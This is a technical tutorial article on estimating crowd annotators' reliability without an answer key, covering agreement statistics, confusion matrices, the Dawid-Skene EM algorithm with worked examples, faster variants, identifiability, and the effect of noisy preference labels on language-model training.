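# Estimating annotator reliability from crowd labels: the Dawid-Skene model, its regularised versions and their use in training language models

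## What problem does estimating annotator reliability solve?

Annotator reliability is how often, or in what pattern, one person's labels match the correct ones. Researchers estimate it when several people have labelled the same items, some of the labels conflict, and there is no complete answer key. This is common in machine learning, where models are trained on examples labelled by hand, and it also happens in medicine when doctors disagree about a diagnosis.

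In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected a data set that has become a standard test case. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to decide whether the second sentence in each of 800 pairs follows from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump" but not from a report that the government plans to raise oil prices. Ten people labelled each pair, and the 8,000 labels cost eight dollars in total.

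Some pairs are harder. Paun and Simpson (2021), in *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators*, give the example of a text arguing that Turkey needs EU membership, followed by the sentence "Turkey to join the EU". The annotators also varied in accuracy. Experts had already labelled the pairs, so Snow and colleagues could check each person's work. Some were very accurate, others were careless, and a few gave answers close to noise.

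Most projects have no expert labels to check against. The usual statistical models assume that each item still has one correct label, the true label, which nobody observes. This is a strong assumption for some tasks. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives sentiment analysis and the evaluation of art as examples where an objective answer may not exist. The assumption is reasonable enough for the sentence pairs, and the task is then to recover each pair's true label from ten conflicting labels.

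### Majority voting

Majority voting, the obvious method, gives each item the label that most annotators chose and counts every annotator equally. With ten labels per pair, it matched the experts' labels on 89.7% of pairs, which is respectable for the price. But *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) notes that majority voting "implicitly assumes equal expertise", and studies of real annotation have repeatedly found that assumption false.

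Majority voting can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Suppose three people label yes-or-no items. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if the best annotator and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or if the best annotator is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best annotator alone.

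But discarding weaker annotators loses information, because someone who is right 60% of the time still does better than chance. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a label from the 90% annotator has odds of 9 to 1 of being correct, and a label from a 60% annotator has odds of 1.5 to 1. These odds multiply when annotators make errors independently, so it should take six of the weaker annotators in agreement (about 11 to 1) to outweigh the stronger one, but under majority voting two are enough. When Snow and colleagues weighted each vote by the annotator's measured performance, accuracy on the sentence pairs rose by about four percentage points on average.

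### Agreement statistics

Annotation projects usually report how well their annotators agree. Raw agreement can be high by luck, so the standard statistics correct for chance. For two annotators the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement in larger groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common interpretation that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses both statistics to assess the people whose ratings are the standard for evaluating an AI judge.

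Neither statistic shows which annotator is right. Suppose two annotators label 100 sentence pairs, each answers "yes" half the time, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On each of the 20 disputed pairs, exactly one annotator is right. The first annotator could have made all 20 mistakes on these pairs, the second could have made all 20, or each could have made ten. Kappa is 0.6 in each case, and it would still be 0.6 if both had also made the same mistakes on some of the 80 pairs where they agreed.

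When one label is rare, kappa can also be low even though annotators almost always agree. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, a 2020 analysis of a language-inference data set, two experts agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare tag applied, yet their kappa was nearly zero. If each expert applied the tag to one example in 200, they would agree about 99% of the time by chance, so their observed agreement would be about what chance would produce.

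In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) call standard agreement measures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality corpus. Artstein's handbook chapter on the subject is more sympathetic, describing agreement studies as useful for exploring patterns in the data, but it notes that a single coefficient for the whole group may mask differences between annotators. Weighting the annotators' votes requires knowing those differences.

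### The confusion matrix

A single accuracy figure per annotator is a start, but people's mistakes have a pattern. A confusion matrix records it. This is a table, one per annotator, of the probability of giving each label for each true label. Paun and Simpson report two typical profiles that a statistical model inferred from the sentence-pair data:

| Annotator | True label | Probability of answering "yes" | Probability of answering "no" |
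| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | yes | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Good | no | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Leaning to "no" | yes | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Leaning to "no" | no | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Each row adds up to 1. An annotator who leans to "no" does well on pairs whose true label is "no" and badly on the rest. If the two true labels are equally common, this annotator's overall accuracy is just under 60%, but that figure doesn't show how much each answer reveals about the true label. The annotator is likely to say "no" whatever the truth is, so a "no" is weak evidence. A "yes" is somewhat better evidence, because it is about twice as likely when the true label is "yes" as when it is "no".

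Accuracy alone can rank annotators in the wrong order. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a project in which ten people rated websites on a four-step scale from "general audience" to pornographic. One of them marked almost everything as "general audience", including an estimated 99% of the pornographic sites. In a simplified version with two categories, where 85% of sites are innocuous, someone who marks every site as innocuous is wrong on only 15% of them. A conscientious annotator who misjudges 20% of the sites in each category would therefore score lower on accuracy.

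The first of these two is a spammer, an annotator whose labels carry no information about the true label. All the rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are the same, because the chance of each answer does not depend on the true label. Someone who flips a coin for every item is also a spammer by this definition.

Ipeirotis also describes the opposite case, in which the chief executive of AdSafe rated sites too strictly. The chief executive marked 80% of general-audience sites as "parental guidance" and every parental-guidance site as "restricted", which gives an error rate of 73% on a realistic mix of sites. These labels are still highly informative, because every site the chief executive marked "parental guidance" was suitable for a general audience. Anyone who knows the confusion matrix can correct most of the errors.

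An adversarial annotator is wrong more often than chance, so reversing their labels would make them informative. The annotator need not be malicious, since someone who misread the instructions and swapped "yes" with "no" also fits the definition. Snow and colleagues' weighting scheme gives a weight of zero to an annotator whose labels are pure noise and a negative weight to an adversarial one.

### From confusion matrices to a true label

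Using the matrices to settle a disagreement requires a likelihood and a prior for each possible true label. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers if that label were correct. The prior is the label's probability before anyone sees the answers.

Suppose one good annotator answers "yes" for a sentence pair and two annotators who lean to "no" answer "no". If the true label is "yes", the probability of these three answers is 0.92 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.365. If it is "no", the probability is 0.13 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.087. The answers are therefore about four times as likely if the true label is "yes". With a prior of one half for each label, "yes" has a probability of 81%, although the majority voted "no".

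The prior can change which label is more probable. If only one pair in ten were a true "yes", the same three answers would give "yes" a probability of about 32%. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's error doesn't change the probability of another's.

Models can also include a prior about the annotators, for instance that most people are better than chance. Annotators often label few items, so the prior can considerably affect estimates of their reliability. Paun and colleagues count 164 annotators in the sentence-pair data, and the median annotator labelled only 20 pairs.

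### Wrong labels in the training of language models

Models trained on the labels learn any errors that remain after this process. Ibrahim and colleagues note that deep learning systems tend to fit the noise in their training labels and then perform poorly on new cases.

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers show people a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. Each answer is called a preference comparison. Some developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Others train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods train the language model to favour whichever response the data mark as better, so a flipped label, meaning a comparison recorded in the wrong direction,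 trains it to favour the worse one. Random flips mostly weaken the training signal, but errors that consistently favour one kind of response could do more damage. If many annotators picked the longer response without reading either, the model would learn to write longer responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, observe that engineering teams usually treat the collected comparisons as correct. A team also cannot identify the bad annotators from the finished model, because training mixes data from many sources.

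### Two sources of evidence about an annotator

The most direct way to measure reliability is to ask questions whose answers are already known, called gold questions. Project managers mix them among the ordinary items without telling the annotators, then compare each person's answers with the known ones.

Someone has to write that answer key, and *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that a set large and varied enough to represent the real data takes significant lead time. Gold questions also use paid labelling time on items that need no label, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If an annotator is right 80% of the time, a score based on ten gold questions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A hundred questions reduce that to 4, but the median annotator in the sentence-pair data labelled only 20 items. A confusion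 matrix needs even more labels, because each row has to be estimated separately. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, collected 40 labels per annotator and described the resulting matrices as noisy.

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out how many gold questions, whose answers are already known, to give each annotator when the answers are numerical, such as prices. If gold questions are the only evidence about annotators, their number should be roughly the square root of the number of items each person labels, so about 10 in 100. The theory does not carry over exactly to yes-or-no labels, but the reasoning still applies. Beyond a modest number of gold questions, another label on an item with an unknown answer is more useful than another gold question.

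Gold questions are also hard to keep secret. Small pools of them repeat, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites cases in which annotators flagged them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that once annotators can work together to identify the gold questions, they can answer only those carefully, and the check stops working.

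The answer key itself may be wrong. In another of their tasks, Snow and colleagues asked annotators which sense of "president" a sentence used. For a sentence about the Egyptian president, the key wrongly gave the sense as the head of a company, and the annotators voted nine to one against it.

Good gold questions are especially hard to find for preference comparisons, because reasonable people may prefer different responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that a gold question needs a near-certain answer and must look like an ordinary item. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, chosen from the comparisons an existing reward model is most confident about. In a test with 90 annotators, such questions separated accurate from inaccurate people better than the survey trick of planting an instruction like "Please select the first option". The most certain comparisons are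 probably also the easiest, so a good score on them shows that someone is paying attention but is weaker evidence of good judgement on close calls.

The other source of evidence is agreement with other annotators. The more often an annotator agrees with the rest, the more accurate they probably are. This method needs no answer key, and Liu, Steyvers and Ihler report that reliabilities estimated this way can be almost as good as those computed from the true labels. Agreement can also supplement gold questions. In their analysis, when there are 2,500 items to label and each annotator answers 100, a model that also uses agreement needs only about two gold questions per annotator instead of ten.

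Judging annotators by how often they agree requires several people to label the same item. Liao and colleagues consider the common practice of buying a fixed number of labels for every item prohibitively expensive for large data sets. The method also assumes that most annotators are mostly right. If the majority makes the same mistake, an annotator who avoids it gets a low score.

How much an annotator's agreement with another counts depends on the other annotator's reliability, which is also unknown. The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 deals with this circularity by estimating the true labels and every annotator's reliability together.

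## How does the Dawid-Skene method work without an answer key?

The method began with medical records, which contain many judgements that a doctor could get wrong. Often nobody can establish the right answer afterwards. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the judgements alone.

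According to R Documentation's *anesthesia* page, their data came from five anaesthetists who read standard forms about 45 patients awaiting surgery and rated each patient's health on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart. The other four each rated them once, so each patient has seven ratings and the data set has 315.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model to the same ratings, with no correct category supplied for any patient. They estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. When a patient truly belonged in category 1, the anaesthetist who did three rounds gave that rating about 86% of the time and chose category 2 about 10% of the time. Most of the anaesthetists' errors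 were one step on the scale. For 40 of the 45 patients, the fitted model assigned almost all the probability to one category, but one patient had a 60% probability of category 2 and 40% of category 1.

### The model

The model is a simplified account of how annotators produce labels. Each item $i$ has a true label $z_i$, one of $K$ possible labels. The class frequency $\pi_k$ is the share of all items whose true label is $k$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. The annotator labels item $i$ by giving a random answer $y_{ij}$, with the probabilities in the matrix row for that item's true label. The randomness stands for everything the model leaves out, such as lapses of attention.

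The model uses the same matrix for every item an annotator labels, so it doesn't account for some items being harder than others. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that the ratings of an item are independent given its true label. Even for the anaesthetist who did three rounds, it treats the three ratings of each form as separate draws from one matrix, although someone who misread a form the first time could easily misread it the same way a few weeks later.

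Under these assumptions, the probability of the answers to one item is easy to write down. If the true label were $k$, it would be the product of one matrix entry per annotator. Since the true label is unknown, the model weights each possibility by its class frequency and adds them up:

$$P(y_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The product covers only the annotators who labelled item $i$. In the previous section's example of one good annotator and two who lean towards "no", the answers had probability 0.365 if the true label was "yes" and 0.087 if it was "no". With equal class frequencies, the likelihood of that item is 0.5 × 0.365 + 0.5 × 0.087, or about 0.226.

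The likelihood of the whole data set is the product over all items:

$$L(\pi, \theta) = \prod_{i} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}} \right)$$

This formula contains the observed labels, the class frequencies and the confusion matrices, but no true labels. It's therefore possible to search for the frequencies and matrices that make the observed labels most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation, without an answer key. The information comes from patterns of agreement. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on almost every yes-or-no item, and annotator 3 agrees with each of them about half the time. Three mediocre annotators would rarely produce this pattern, but two accurate annotators and a spammer would produce it easily. (Whether the pattern points to only one set of matrices is the subject of the next section.)

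The method has to estimate many unknowns. Each person's matrix for $K$ labels has $K(K-1)$ free entries, because each row must add up to 1. The anaesthetists' matrices have 12 free entries each, or 60 in total. With three free class frequencies, the model has 63 numbers to estimate from 315 ratings.

### If the accuracies were known

It helps to begin with the easier problem of finding the true labels when the matrices are already known. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true label:

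$$P(z_i = k \mid y_i) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

For each item, the best rule is to choose the label with the highest probability given the annotators' answers. That probability is the label's chance of being right, so no other rule can get more items right on average.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a vote. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, describe it as weighted voting, in contrast to majority voting. The weights are simplest in the one-coin model, where each annotator has a single accuracy $p_j$ that is the same for every true label. With two equally common labels, A and B,

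$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_{j \text{ said } A} w_j \; - \sum_{j \text{ said } B} w_j, \qquad w_j = \log \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}$$

Each weight is the logarithm of the annotator's odds of being right. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 0.85. Suppose the first says A and the others say B. The total is then 2.94 for A and 2.23 for B. The difference of 0.71 corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1, so A has a probability of about 0.67, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

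The 0.95 annotator's weight is larger than the other two weights combined, so the best rule for these three people is always to follow that annotator. This rule is right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for majority voting. The other two labels still affect the probability that the 0.95 annotator is right, which is 0.67 when both of the others disagree and more than 0.99 when both agree.

As in Snow and colleagues' weighting scheme, an annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and an adversarial annotator gets a negative weight. If all annotators are equally accurate and better than chance, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to majority voting.

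If there are $K > 2$ labels and an annotator's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes $\log \frac{(K-1)p_j}{1-p_j}$. An annotator who is right 40% of the time on a four-label task has a positive weight, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

With full confusion matrices, the weight depends on the answer as well as the annotator. For the annotator in the previous section who leans towards "no", a "yes" adds log(0.37/0.18), or 0.72, in favour of "yes", while a "no" adds only log(0.82/0.63), or 0.26, in favour of "no".

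### Estimating both at once

In practice the confusion matrices are unknown. They would be easy to estimate if we knew the true labels, just as the labels are easy to estimate from the matrices. For each true label $k$, we would take the items with that label that annotator $j$ labelled and count the share to which $j$ gave each answer.

Dawid and Skene guessed either the true labels or the annotators' error rates, used that guess to estimate the other, and then alternated between the two. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm whose general form was then two years old. It repeats two steps.

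The E-step applies the Bayes formula above to every item, using the current class frequencies and matrices as if they were correct. This gives $q_{ik}$, the probability that item $i$ has true label $k$.

The M-step then re-estimates the frequencies and matrices by counting, with these probabilities in place of the missing true labels:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{i} q_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i \,:\, y_{ij} = l} q_{ik}}{\sum_{i \text{ labelled by } j} q_{ik}}$$

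Here $I$ is the number of items. An item with a 70% probability of being an A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. If an annotator labelled it A, the method adds 0.7 to their count of A items labelled correctly and 0.3 to their count of B items mislabelled as A.

Fractional counting looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the likelihood. Maximising the likelihood directly is awkward because its logarithm contains, for every item, the logarithm of a sum. Write $a_{ik} = \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ for the terms in that sum. Because the logarithm curves downwards, any set of probabilities $q_{ik}$ that adds up to 1 for the item gives a lower bound:

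$$\log \sum_k a_{ik} \;\geq\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{a_{ik}}{q_{ik}}$$

The two sides are equal when $q_{ik} = a_{ik} / \sum_m a_{im}$, which is the Bayes formula. The E-step therefore raises the bound to equal the log-likelihood at the current estimates.

The M-step holds the $q_{ik}$ fixed and looks for the frequencies and matrices that make the bound as high as possible. Only part of the bound depends on them:

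$$\sum_i \sum_k q_{ik} \Big( \log \pi_k + \sum_j \log \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}} \Big)$$

The expression now has no logarithms of sums, so each row of each matrix can be handled separately. For annotator $j$'s row for true label $k$, let $n_l$ be the fractional count of items with true label $k$ that the annotator labelled $l$. The row contributes $\sum_l n_l \log \theta_{j,k,l}$, and the row's entries must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one entry to another must not change this contribution to first order, so the derivative $n_l / \theta_{j,k,l}$ must be the same for every $l$. The entries are therefore proportional to the counts, which is the M-step formula. The same argument gives the formula for the class frequencies.

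The derivation also shows why an EM iteration never lowers the log-likelihood. After the E-step the bound equals the log-likelihood, the M-step cannot lower the bound, and the log-likelihood is never below the bound.

Paun and Simpson fitted the model to the 800 sentence pairs from the previous section. The model estimated a 48 to 52 split between the two true labels, close to the even split in the experts' labels. A simpler model, with one confusion matrix shared by all annotators, estimated a 55 to 45 split.

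### Five items by hand

In a small example, three annotators label five items A or B. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses the one-coin model and fixes both class frequencies at one half. The M-step then computes only the average probability that each annotator's labels are right.

Before the first M-step, the method needs some initial probabilities for the true labels. The usual choice is the share of votes for each label:

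| Item | Labels from annotators 1, 2, 3 | Share of votes for A | Probability of A after the first E-step | Probability of A in the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, A, A | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | A, A, B | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | B, B, B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, A | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 5 | B, B, A | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 |

Based on the vote shares, annotator 1 has a probability of 1 of being right on items 1 and 3, and 0.67 on each of the others. The average is (1 + 0.67 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.67) / 5, or 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.73 for annotator 2 and 0.67 for annotator 3.

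The E-step uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each label. The odds that annotators 1, 2 and 3 are right are 4, 2.75 and 2. On item 2, annotators 1 and 2 say A and annotator 3 says B, so the odds for A are 4 × 2.75 / 2 = 5.5 and the probability is 0.85. On item 4, annotators 1 and 3 say A and annotator 2 says B, so the odds for A are 4 × 2 / 2.75 = 2.9 and the probability is 0.74. Both items had a two-to-one vote for A, but the probability is lower for item 4 because the annotator who chose B there has a higher estimated accuracy than the one who chose B on item 2.

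Another M-step gives accuracies of 0.87, 0.77 and 0.59. The table follows the estimates further and includes the likelihood of all fifteen labels:

| Stage | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Likelihood (× 100,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From vote shares | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 5.3 |
| After one more pass | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 7.1 |
| After two more passes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 8.0 |
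| Limit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8.8 |

Annotator 1 is never in the minority, so the first M-step gives annotator 1 the highest estimated accuracy. Annotator 1's vote then gets more weight in the next E-step, which moves the estimated true labels closer to annotator 1's labels, and the next M-step raises annotator 1's estimated accuracy again. In the limit, annotator 1's estimated accuracy is 100%, and the estimated accuracy of each of the other two is the share of items on which they agree with annotator 1.

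Five items are too few to justify that much confidence. An annotator who is right 80% of the time would label all five correctly about a third of the time. An estimated accuracy of 1 gives annotator 1 infinite weight, so no number of annotators with lower estimated accuracy could outvote them on a new item. The final labels match those from majority voting, but the label for item 4 is now supposedly certain, even though one in three annotators disagreed with it.

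Real data produce the same overconfidence. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and that the 1979 paper already contains examples. The anaesthetists' ratings suggest that this can happen when very few patients belong to a category. In the 2023 analysis, category 4 was the most probable for only one of the 45 patients. If that patient alone belongs there, each anaesthetist who did a single round has only one rating from which to estimate a row of four probabilities, so maximum likelihood sets the probability of that rating to 1 and the other three to 0. When Pullin and colleagues compared a single best estimate with an average over all the plausible ones, the broad conclusions were the same but the single estimate was overconfident. Adding prior information about annotators, covered in a later section, also moderates such estimates.

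### Starting points

Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to obtain maximum likelihood estimates. It is sure in that the likelihood never falls from one pass to the next. But EM can stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the likelihood even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore stress choosing the starting values carefully.

The five items show the problem if EM starts from accuracies of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.95, perhaps because someone believes annotator 3 is an expert. The estimates then move towards 0.6, 0.4 and 1, so annotator 3 becomes the perfect one, and the estimated true labels differ from the majority on items 2 and 5. The likelihood in the limit is 3.7 on the table's scale, less than half of 8.8, but further passes will not move the estimates away from this solution.

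If EM starts from accuracies of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5, it estimates instead that annotator 2 is perfect and that the others have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4. The likelihood is 8.8, the same as when annotator 1 is perfect. The two solutions give different answers for item 4, and the fifteen labels provide no basis for choosing between them. A common precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. That would rule out the solution in which annotator 3 is perfect, but it could not break the tie between the other two.

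EM can also get stuck at its starting point. If every annotator begins with an accuracy of 0.5, the labels carry no information, so the E-step gives every item a probability of one half and the M-step returns accuracies of 0.5 again. In the full model, if every item begins with the same probabilities, the rows of each annotator's confusion matrix come out identical, which makes everyone a spammer, and the next E-step changes nothing. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, credit the 1979 paper with warning that such a symmetric start is a saddle point, a point that is flat but not a maximum.

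Starting from the votes avoids this problem. This is reasonable if most annotators are better than chance, since the initial labels are then mostly right and EM only has to refine them. If the majority is often wrong, EM starts from bad labels and may converge to a solution that reproduces their errors. Michael Jordan and his co-authors instead get rough starting estimates from a spectral method (a calculation based on matrix algebra, here applied to the annotators' joint answers), then refine them by optimising the Dawid-Skene likelihood.

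The method converges slowly. Near the end of the five-item example, each pass closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap between annotator 1's estimated accuracy and 100%. One pass takes little computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of labels, but a large project may need many passes. Sinha and colleagues wanted to stop when the estimated labels no longer changed, but on a data set of 4,628 items about user engagement, the original method had not reached that point after 100 passes. They decided instead to stop once the class frequencies changed by less than 0.0001.

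### Rounding the probabilities

Sinha and colleagues designed Fast Dawid-Skene to need fewer passes than the original. The only difference is that it gives each item its most probable label after each E-step, so the M-step counts whole items instead of fractions. An item with a 51% probability of being an A counts as an A just as much as one with a 99% probability. This makes Fast Dawid-Skene a hard-assignment variant of EM.

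The hard version starts from the majority labels for the five items, which are A, A, B, A and B. Annotator 1 matches all five, annotator 2 matches four and annotator 3 matches three, so the first M-step gives accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The next E-step leaves the labels unchanged, so the algorithm stops. It reaches in one pass the values that ordinary EM approaches slowly, including the unwarranted certainty that annotator 1 is always right.

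Rounding changes what the algorithm maximises. Ordinary EM adds up the probabilities of all possible true labels for each item, whereas the hard version scores only the label it has chosen. Sinha and colleagues prove that this score never falls from one pass to the next. Because there are finitely many ways to label the items, the score must stop rising after a finite number of passes. As with ordinary EM, the result may still be only a local optimum. Checking every possible set of true labels is infeasible, because the 800 yes-or-no sentence pairs have 2<sup>800</sup> of them.

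In tests on seven data sets, the fast version took between about a third and an eighth of the original's time. The original reached a higher likelihood on all seven, as expected, because the fast version is not designed to maximise it. Accuracy was still similar on most of them. The clearest exception was LabelMe, a collection of images with eight possible categories and at most three labels per image, where the fast version was less accurate. With so few labels and so many categories, the early estimates for many images are probably far from certain, and rounding discards that uncertainty.

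A hybrid algorithm runs ordinary EM until the class frequencies have nearly settled, then switches to hard assignments. In the same tests, it reached almost the same likelihood as the original and was about 1.5 to 5 times faster in running time.

A higher likelihood does not always mean better labels. Sinha and colleagues also tested a task in which an item could have several correct answers, treating each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no item. The fast version was right 94.1% of the time after two passes, compared with 88.7% for the original after about 30 passes and 89.3% for the hybrid, which follows the original for most of its run. The likelihood measures how well the model accounts for the annotators' answers, so when the model's assumptions are wrong, fitting those answers more closely can move the estimated labels away from the correct ones.

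## When does disagreement alone reveal who is accurate?

EM searches for the accuracies that make the observed labels most likely, but more than one set of accuracies may fit the labels equally well. In the five-item example, two different sets had the same likelihood. More items would usually break such a tie, but some ties remain however many items the annotators label. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. For the one-coin model, a little algebra shows when the annotators' accuracies are identifiable.

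### Three agreement rates

If the two possible labels are coded as +1 and −1, the product of two annotators' labels for the same item is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the true label does not affect the product.

Let $a_j = 2p_j - 1$, where $p_j$ is annotator $j$'s accuracy. This is the average of a score that is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when the annotator is wrong. It equals 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for a spammer, and it is negative for an adversarial annotator. The product of two annotators' labels is also the product of their scores, so under conditional independence its average is

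$$C_{12} = a_1 a_2$$

$C_{12}$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which anyone can calculate without an answer key. A third annotator adds $C_{13} = a_1 a_3$ and $C_{23} = a_2 a_3$. Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third leaves only $a_1$:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\, C_{13}}{C_{23}}$$

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 77% of items, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of $C$ are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. Then $a_1^2$ is 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so $a_1$ is 0.9 and annotator 1's accuracy is 0.95. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for annotator 2 and 0.7 for annotator 3. It uses only the agreement rates to find the accuracies that weighted voting needs.

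Two annotators are not enough. If we know only that $a_1 a_2 = 0.54$, the accuracies could be 95% and 80%, or 77% and 100%, or 87% each. The third annotator also has to be informative. If the third annotator is a spammer, $C_{13}$ and $C_{23}$ are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

There is an exception when one label is more common than the other. If 70% of items are truly "yes", a one-coin annotator with 95% accuracy answers "yes" 68% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy does so 62% of the time. An annotator's share of "yes" answers is therefore evidence of their accuracy. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) analysed an estimator based on this idea in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*. The estimator fails when the labels are equally common. It also depends heavily on the one-coin assumption, since an annotator who tends to answer "yes" whatever the item would look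 accurate.

With three annotators there are as many agreement rates as accuracies, so no agreement rate is left over to test the model. A fourth annotator adds three agreement rates but only one accuracy. The model then predicts, for example, that $C_{12} C_{34}$ equals $C_{13} C_{24}$, and a clear mismatch would be evidence against it. Such a mismatch could arise because some annotators share mistakes, which a later section covers.

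### Reversing everyone's accuracy

If $a_1 = 0.9$ fits the agreement rates, so does $a_1 = -0.9$. The other two values must then be −0.6 and −0.4, so the three accuracies become 5%, 20% and 30%, and every estimated true label is reversed. The two explanations give the observed labels the same probability, as Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) point out in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

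Some outside information is needed to tell who is accurate. Karger and colleagues assume that the crowd's average accuracy is above one half, which still allows for some adversarial annotators. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) builds the same assumption into its algorithm for the one-coin model. If the estimated accuracies average below chance, the algorithm reverses them all.

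Karger and colleagues also justify the assumption by defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. The assumption then holds automatically, but the method estimates the crowd's consensus, which may be wrong.

A gold question, whose answer is already known, can also show which explanation is right. In the example, the best estimated labels are 95% right under the first explanation and 5% right under the second. If the estimated label for a gold question matches the known answer, that match multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by 19.

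The ambiguity grows with the number of labels. In the full Dawid-Skene model, we can swap the true labels around without changing the probability of the data, as long as we reorder the class frequencies and the rows of every confusion matrix to match. The anaesthetists' four health categories therefore give 24 versions of the model that fit the data equally well. The usual remedy, described in the 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, is to assume that an annotator's most probable answer for each true label is the correct one.

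*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) addresses a harder case in which adversaries may cooperate and need not follow the Dawid-Skene model. The agreement rates of honest annotators still follow a restricted mathematical pattern, which the method uses to divide the crowd into two groups. This requires more honest annotators than the square of the number of labels, so at least five for a yes-or-no task. Identifying which group is honest also requires one trusted annotator or the assumption that honest annotators are the majority.

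### A hundred shared items

The formula for $a_1$ is exact only when the agreement rates are exact. With 100 shared items, the standard error of $C_{23} = 0.24$ is $\sqrt{(1 - 0.24^2)/100}$, or about 0.10. If $C_{23}$ is one standard error too low and the other two agreement rates are at their true values, annotator 1's estimated accuracy is 1.08, which is impossible. If $C_{23}$ is one standard error too high, the estimate is 0.88.

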